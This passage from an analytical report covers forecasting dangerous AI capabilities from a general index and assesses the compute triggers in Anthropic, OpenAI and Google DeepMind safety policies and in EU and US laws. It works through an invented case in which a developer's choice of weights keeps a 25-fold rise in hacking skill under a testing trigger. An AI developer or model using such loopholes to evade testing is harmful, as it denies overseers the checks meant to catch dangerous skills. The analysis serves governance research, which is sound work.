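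The pace may have changed. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had recently sped up about twofold, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. If the whole frontier moved at 28 points a year, it would reach any given index in half the time. However, a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts by a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that each leading developer has sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, a forecaster should expect faster progress while Anthropic leads, but has no reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

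### Why a smooth index can produce an abrupt hazard

The ten-step attack described earlier works 35% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and 82% of the time at 98%. A gain of eight percentage points per step more than doubles the success rate of the attack. If each step follows the formula above with a slope of 0.25, that gain takes

ln(49 / 9) / 0.25 ≈ 6.8 index points

because the odds of success rise from 9 to 1 to 49 to 1. At 14 points a year, this takes about six months.

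The rise looks even more sudden from the beginning. The next table shows this with the same invented slope, starting when the model succeeds at each step half the time.

| Rise in the index | Time at 14 points a year | Success on one step | Success on the ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3 months | 73% | 4% |
| 8 | 7 months | 88% | 28% |
| 12 | 10 months | 95% | 62% |
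| 16 | 14 months | 98% | 83% |

A tester who tried the whole attack ten times would probably see no successes at the start or at three months, and about three at seven months. A tester who recorded each step would have plenty of warning. This is a good reason to report how many steps a model completes, as AISI does for its simulated networks.

In real attacks, agents can retry a failed step, and one very hard step can block an attack however reliable the others are. Reliability also varies between attempts, and a model that does every step well on some attempts and badly on others will complete more attacks than its average reliability suggests. The real rise in completed attacks may therefore start earlier and be less steep.

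The same arithmetic helps explain the growth of time horizons. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider the number of steps n that a model can complete at a fixed success rate q when it fails each step with probability ε:

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

A model with a 10% error rate per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time, and a model with a 2% error rate can complete one of about 34 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at that success rate.

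Fogelson and colleagues also connect the error rate to effective compute. If errors fall in proportion to a model's loss (its average error when predicting text), standard scaling laws imply that halving them takes about 90 times as much compute. Training compute for large models has historically grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms add a tenfold annual gain, so effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, errors would halve and horizons would double about every 17 months, but METR has measured a doubling time of about four months. Better text prediction therefore can't explain most of the recent growth in horizons. Reasoning training, which can teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, is a plausible explanation for much of the rest.

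### Whether sudden abilities are an effect of the metric

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in what models can do since 2022, when several groups reported abilities that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire all at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, defines such an "emergent" ability in the usual way, as one where performance stays at chance until a certain scale and then rises well above chance. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, results from weaker models would give no warning.

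Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. If an answer counts only when every token is correct, accuracy behaves like the success rate on the ten-step attack, and smooth improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist.

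Later work found cases that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, measuring both accuracy and the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Both measures stayed flat until a model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. A forecaster who knew that level could predict the improvement, but would have to see some models pass it first to learn what it was.

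The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to the statistics used to dismiss jumps in performance. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results would fall below one published threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The survey also points to tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where performance still jumps when it is measured with a different metric.

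*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained very small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those seen in training, the results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. The average over many training runs can therefore rise smoothly even though each run either acquires the ability or doesn't. Developers train only a few very large models, so a forecast for the next one might have to give the probability that it has the skill rather than its expected level of skill. The tasks in the study were simple, however, and nobody has shown the same pattern for a dangerous capability in a frontier model.

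Even if most jumps come from the choice of metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, changing the metric doesn't make an abrupt hazard less dangerous. An exploit that almost works gives an attacker no access, so for many hazards the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about capabilities whose harm comes mostly from crossing a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Continuous measures are still valuable because they can show how close a model is to that threshold.

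### When the hazard departs from the index

In all the invented examples so far, the hazard follows the index exactly, however suddenly it appears. A true departure happens when the domain residual moves:

domain skill = index + domain residual

Suppose success on the first invented task rises from 12% to 88%. If the index rose from 150 to 166, the residual hasn't changed and the forecaster's curve was right. If the index rose only to 158, the model has the skill the curve predicts at 166, and its residual has risen to +8. The success rate rises by the same amount in both cases, so that rise alone can't show whether the model has departed from the curve.

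An uncertain residual makes the forecast date uncertain too. If a hazard requires domain skill K, today's index is I, the index rises by g points a year and the residual R stays constant, then

years until the hazard = (K − R − I) / g

With K = 188, I = 174 and g = 14, a model with no residual reaches the threshold in a year. A model with a residual of +5 takes about 8 months, and one with −5 takes about 16. Error in the index adds to the uncertainty. If the index and the residual have independent errors of ±5 points each, the combined error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. This makes the date uncertain by six months in either direction, compared with about four from the index alone.

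Residuals of this size are realistic. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index at 170, four points above its general index, and its software index two points below the general index. The six-point difference between the two skills is about five months of progress.

Mythos Preview shows how large a single surprise can be. Epoch AI estimated its cyber lead at 3 to 13 months, which equals about 3.5 to 15 index points at 14 points a year. On a task with a slope of 0.25 where the trend predicted 50% success, the model would have succeeded between 71% and 98% of the time. Most of that surprise may have come from the model's general lead rather than its residual, but defenders would have faced the same attacks either way. Mythos Preview attracted attention because it was exceptional, so its lead is a poor estimate of the typical error.

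Forecasts based on an average residual will also tend to predict too late a date. A model's level of the dangerous capability depends on the sum of its index and residual, so with several developers near the frontier, the first model to reach a dangerous level will often have a positive residual. The error grows if developers start to train for the skill. In the example above, a residual that grew by 4 points a year would shorten the time to the dangerous level from 12 months to about 9.

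### How published forecasts have done

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates to predict users' preference ratings, and those ratings to predict benchmark scores. Theirs is one of the few two-step forecasts that include a dangerous capability. They fitted the first step to only the best models of each period and the second to all the models. They forecast scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, as well as on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts).

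They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, and the difference can be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which also scored forecasts from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public.

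| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Median survey forecast, for the end of 2025 | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (low elicitation), 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (low), 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both forecasts were too high for software (if we use the high-elicitation figure) and much too low for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues used the same projected rating for every benchmark, so if their only mistake had been to underestimate general progress, the software forecast would also have been too low. At least one of the curves they used to convert general capability into a benchmark score must therefore have been wrong.

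That is some evidence that cyber skill moved ahead of general capability, but there are other explanations. Pimpale and colleagues pointed out that testers had put little effort into eliciting good performance on Cybench before 2025. Better scaffolds could therefore have raised later scores. SWE-bench Verified may also have a practical ceiling below 90%. Epoch AI found that the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, and Codesota's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a score of 80.8% in February 2026, no higher than the best result two months earlier.

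The forecast dates were further off. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached that score in February 2026, about ten months early and just outside the interval. In every trial, it solved all 35 of the exercises that Anthropic runs, and it would have scored 87.5% on the full set of 40 even if it had failed the other five. RE-Bench scores also reached the human level a year before the expected date of December 2026, but that was within the forecast's interval of August 2025 to May 2033, which was too wide to be very informative. The model that reached the human level had attempted only five of the seven RE-Bench problems.

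The people in the survey made the same error on Cybench for partly different reasons. Many didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and some expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* adds that the survey's organizers had missed an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute, so forecasters may have started from too low a score.

Expecting fast progress in general did not make forecasts accurate on every benchmark. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, forecast Cybench well. But according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their worst results came from predicting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. The group's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*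 gives the actual figure as 74.5%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts in biology. The rise in the last rating is weak evidence for this, because the rating reflects OpenAI's caution as well as its models' abilities, and an event with a 30% chance is not very surprising.

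Overall, these forecasts were reasonably accurate on general skills but too low on the two weapons-related hazards. They cover a single year and share many assumptions, so they are weak evidence of a lasting bias.

### Compute, index, date or the hazard's own trend

Pimpale and colleagues also compared six ways of forecasting scores on ordinary benchmarks. They trained each method on earlier models, used it to predict the scores of the best models in the next period, and measured the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1.

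| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Rating from users' preferences | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date gave the best forecasts when combined with a measure of general capability. The study's own forecasts still used the preference rating because it was available for almost every leading model. The comparison included few frontier models and no dangerous capabilities, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

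Once a model exists, its index is a more useful predictor than its release date. In the separate test described earlier, which used scores from released models, predictions from the general component had less than half the typical error of predictions from release date. The index is therefore a good way to choose which new models to test first for a hazard. Before release, a model has no score, so its release date is often the best substitute, as long as the industry keeps its recent pace.

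Training compute is a more useful basis for forecasts than the date when compute growth speeds up or slows down. If developers ran short of chips or money, a forecast that extended the past trend by date would keep rising at the old rate, while one based on compute would rise more slowly. Compute also works well for forecasts within one family of models, where the methods stay much the same. A developer also knows how much compute it plans to use before training begins.

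Over longer periods and across developers, a forecast has to include gains from better algorithms, which makes it very uncertain. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms contribute a further 2-fold to 50-fold (Epoch AI's 80% interval), then effective compute grows 5-fold to 125-fold a year. With a slope of 0.20, the highest that Ho and colleagues found for Llama models, the index would rise by roughly 8 to 23 points a year. The middle of that range, about 15 points, agrees with the observed trend, but the range is too wide to usefully predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

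Of the four, only the hazard's own trend can show a lasting difference in pace between the hazard and general capability. It works best with many results, a stable test and tasks that current models still fail. Cyber time horizons met these conditions only briefly. AISI's estimate of their yearly growth roughly doubled within three months, and soon afterwards the best models could complete almost all the tasks. For cyber skill, a forecaster can at least track this trend alongside the index and investigate when the two diverge.

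There is no such check for practical help with biology. Written tests have produced enough results to fit a curve, but the mid-2025 trial with 153 novices is the only large trial in a real laboratory. It gives one point on the curve from index to laboratory success, which isn't enough to determine both the curve's slope and the task's difficulty.

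## Rules triggered by compute

A rule needs a definite point at which a developer has to test a model or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once used effective compute to set that point, but no longer do. Lawmakers use raw training compute, which is easier to count but a worse guide to what a model can do. Either kind of trigger can leave a model untested if its developer improves one dangerous skill in isolation.

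### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company gave each new model a quick check first. The model needed full testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one, and either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, its effective compute had risen at least fourfold.
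- Six months' worth of finetuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much they added. The officer responsible for the policy could also order a full test at any time. A full test meant mapping the likely threats, showing that the model lacked the relevant skills, trying to draw those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecasting how far the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish each test within about a month.

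In August 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, released less than three months earlier. The policy therefore did not require a full test, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway.

Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not yet had reinforcement learning. It planned to measure that performance on a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Models mostly practice hacking during reinforcement learning, so only the six-month condition would have covered it. Anthropic also kept cyber skill under assessment but had no formal threshold for it, so the mix may have given hacking tests no weight.

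The two conditions were closer than they look. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a fourfold rise takes

months = 12 × ln 4 / ln G

At the 25-fold annual growth estimated earlier, that takes about five months, so both conditions would usually have been met at around the same time. The estimate is rough, since it would take ten months at fivefold annual growth and three and a half months at 125-fold. The compute condition would have mattered most when a single model made an unusually large jump.

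### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's original 2023 policy also required a safety margin. A model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. If that was true, and Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase, the model would still be at least a 1.5-fold increase (6/4) away from that level.

To establish such a buffer, testers need to know how a hazard changes with effective compute, which forecasters don't know either. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not give confident predictions. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought that this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale,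 but that precise predictions might become necessary later.

A sixfold rise in effective compute within the buffer could raise a model's ECI score by roughly 5 to 9 points, based on the slopes that Ho and colleagues found for Llama models. In the earlier table for a ten-step attack, a rise of 8 points took the success rate from 0.1% to 28%.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts from its staff and lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

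### The triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 had similar triggers with different numbers. The last column of the table shows how long each rise in effective compute would take, again assuming 25-fold annual growth.

| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Calendar interval | Time the rise would take |
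|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | none | 2.6 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 3 months of finetuning progress | 6.7 months |

OpenAI also promised to test after any major algorithmic breakthrough. None of the companies published a method that would let outsiders calculate a new model's effective compute, so outsiders could not check whether a trigger had applied.

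Both companies replaced these numbers in 2025. OpenAI now applies its framework to any new or updated system that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds. Google DeepMind committed to regularly testing its most powerful models, along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. These rules are tied more directly to the hazards, but they depend more on the developer's judgement.

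### How a 25-fold rise can stay under a fourfold trigger

An invented case shows what averaging can hide. Suppose a developer improves its general methods and training so that effective compute rises 2.5-fold on every kind of task. It also trains the model heavily on hacking, which adds a further tenfold gain on cyber tasks alone. Effective compute for cyber has then risen 25-fold. If cyber tests have a weight of 20% and the developer takes a weighted geometric mean, the overall rise is

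2.5^0.8 × 25^0.2 = 2.5 × 10^0.2 ≈ 3.96

This is just under 4, so the compute condition does not require a full test.

The result is sensitive to the weights and the type of mean. With a weight of 21%, the mean would be 4.05, and the developer would have to test. An arithmetic mean with the original weights would give 7.0. Anthropic never specified which kind of mean it would use, though a geometric mean is the natural choice for quantities that multiply. A developer that chooses the weights and the mean after seeing the results can decide whether its own trigger applies.

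For any general gain g and cyber weight w, the largest rise in cyber that keeps the mean below 4 is

g × (4 / g)^(1/w)

| General gain | Largest hidden cyber rise, weight 20% | Largest hidden cyber rise, weight 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no change) | 1,024× | 16× |
| 2× | 64× | 8× |
| 2.5× | 26× | 6.4× |
| 3× | 13× | 5.3× |

The trigger is therefore weakest in the case that worries proponents of the targeted view, where a developer improves one skill and little else. When general capability is rising quickly, it is harder for a specialized model to stay under the limit.

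By the same Llama slopes, a further tenfold gain in cyber would give a domain residual of roughly 7 to 11 points, or five to nine months of recent progress. The best estimate for Mythos Preview was only about two months. No known model has had a residual as large as this hypothetical one, but a developer might produce one if it tried.

### From a rise in compute to a rate of progress

Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic does not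 define "significantly" numerically.

Anthropic still uses effective compute, but to illustrate how fast AI progress would have to be before it treats AI research as automated. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set this threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, which is harder because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

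The current text gives an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, effective compute would rise ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by

9 × 9 = 81

so a doubled rate means an 81-fold rise in one year, not an 18-fold one. On a capability index, which follows the logarithm of effective compute, this is simply twice as many points.

Meeting the threshold in this way requires Anthropic to observe or expect a rate of progress at least double both what it would have seen without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added in version 3.4 that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold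 can also be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

This threshold tests pace, and it soon proved as hard to apply as the sixfold buffer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but that those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

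Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's range for Anthropic's recent acceleration is 1.3 to 3. The cause is also uncertain, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as finding that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future research.

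Acting on a forecast makes sense for a rate, since a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

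A warning about the pace of progress is useful for every hazard, but it would not reveal a model like the hypothetical hacking specialist, because that model's general capability rises only moderately.

Anthropic's policy has separate capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyber operations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, note that the company dropped cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. Six weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless held back Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking skill. The company can therefore act on a hazard that its formal policy leaves out, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to in such cases.

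The consequences of meeting a threshold have also changed. Williams and Freund say the old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not make a model safe enough, and that the new one drops this commitment. Meeting the threshold for automated research now triggers ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development, and systematic tests of how models behave. Stricter measures are only recommendations for the whole industry. One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. A developer choosing the weights in an average would have the same incentive.

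Rules may soon govern the pace of AI development itself. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. A legal speed limit would need a better measure of progress than the one that led to the dispute over 1.97.

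### Legal thresholds on training compute

Laws avoid some of these problems by counting C, the training computation itself, and ignoring A, the efficiency of the methods.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties for models or developers above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
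| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, with a published safety framework for the largest developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's compute total includes later finetuning and reinforcement learning. The state's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

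Raw compute can be measured clearly, but the danger associated with a given amount changes as methods improve. Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to reach some dangerous skill. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, another developer could reach it with 10²³ FLOP in 2026. Under Epoch AI's interval of twofold to fiftyfold a year, the compute needed in 2026 could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models with that skill, while more unremarkable models exceed it as training budgets grow.

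Basing the threshold on effective compute instead of training compute would, in principle, correct for better methods. But legislators would have to choose a baseline method and a set of tasks, and regulators would have to verify a quantity that companies struggled to calculate. It would be simpler to revise the threshold regularly, which the AI Act allows the Commission to do. However, revising one general threshold would not help with a model that is dangerous in a single field.

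Raw compute is especially insensitive to targeted training, because the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically use less than 1% of the original training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could train an open model intensively on hacking and stay far below that threshold.

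### Compute as a first filter

In the best-known defence of legal thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Their argument does not depend on compute being an accurate measure of danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, outsiders can verify the amount, and the developer can't easily reduce it without losing capability. Because large training runs are expensive, a threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler would decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do, not by compute alone.

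Later the same year, Hooker replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and techniques applied after pretraining can greatly increase capability with little compute. Policymakers have also shown little ability to predict which level of compute will matter. She recommends thresholds that adjust over time and a risk index that includes more than compute.

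The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, since both want tests and other measures alongside compute. They disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss. Ren and colleagues found high correlations between training compute and hazardous knowledge. These correlations are fairly good evidence for a coarse filter, but a poor guide to how two similar models differ.

Reasoning training has strengthened Hooker's side since 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and science tests. The usual estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For the model behind R1, that is

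6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the total to about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold. A filter based on compute alone would have missed a model with near-frontier reasoning ability.

Ord's argument about adding compute when a model is used supports the same conclusion, although Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute usually still perform better when all models use the same number of tokens. It therefore still makes sense to examine the largest training runs first. Low training compute is a much weaker reason to leave a model unexamined, particularly if its developer has the data and skill to train a specialized model.

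### Triggers closer to the hazard

A developer could keep the fourfold rule but apply it to each hazard separately, with a full test whenever any hazard passes the limit. In the invented case, the 25-fold rise in cyber would then require an immediate test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used raw compute, is a precedent for treating fields differently. It set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

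Separate triggers for each hazard produce more false alarms. If a developer tracks three hazards and each measurement has an independent 10% chance of wrongly exceeding the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. Separate triggers also require good tests in each field. Cyber tests are plentiful, but the best models soon approach the maximum score. Written biology tests are easy to run but measure practical help in a laboratory poorly, so a biological trigger would probably respond first to gains in knowledge and reasoning.

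A calendar rule needs no measurement and leaves no weights to adjust, but capabilities can grow substantially between tests. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber horizons grow 2.4-fold in six months. If the larger token budget implies a doubling every 2.9 months, they grow about fourfold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. If a six-monthly test had coincided with Opus 4.6, the next would not have been due until August. Testing every month would shorten the gap but leave less time for each test, which was Anthropic's complaint about testing every three months.

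Testing every new checkpoint before anyone uses it would assess the model when its risk changes. It would also have covered both versions of Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills differed noticeably. Full tests that take a month are too slow to run on every checkpoint, but a developer could screen each one with a short set of tests covering every hazard and run the full tests when a result looked unusual.

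The screen would need a generous token budget, because small budgets understate the capabilities of the newest models most. A cyber screen need not be expensive, since 100 runs at the average cost of AISI's longer tests would cost about $1,000. Deciding which intermediate versions count as new checkpoints is harder, because a developer can save thousands during training. A reasonable rule might cover every version that staff or customers are about to use, and any version that has just completed a substantial round of targeted training.

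Rules can apply to the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. Such a rule would cover models below a compute threshold, models used only inside the company, and changes in training methods that add little compute. Anthropic's Risk Reports have some of these features, since they cover all public models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks. But Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must undergo outside review only in narrow circumstances.

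A spending or revenue limit would miss a small company that specializes an open model for hacking, and a compute threshold usually would too. The security company Armadin reported surpassing public cyber benchmarks after four weeks of work, so such specialization may not require a frontier developer's budget. A rule may reach these specialized models most easily when the open model is released, if the original developer has to test what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI did this kind of testing with gpt-oss.
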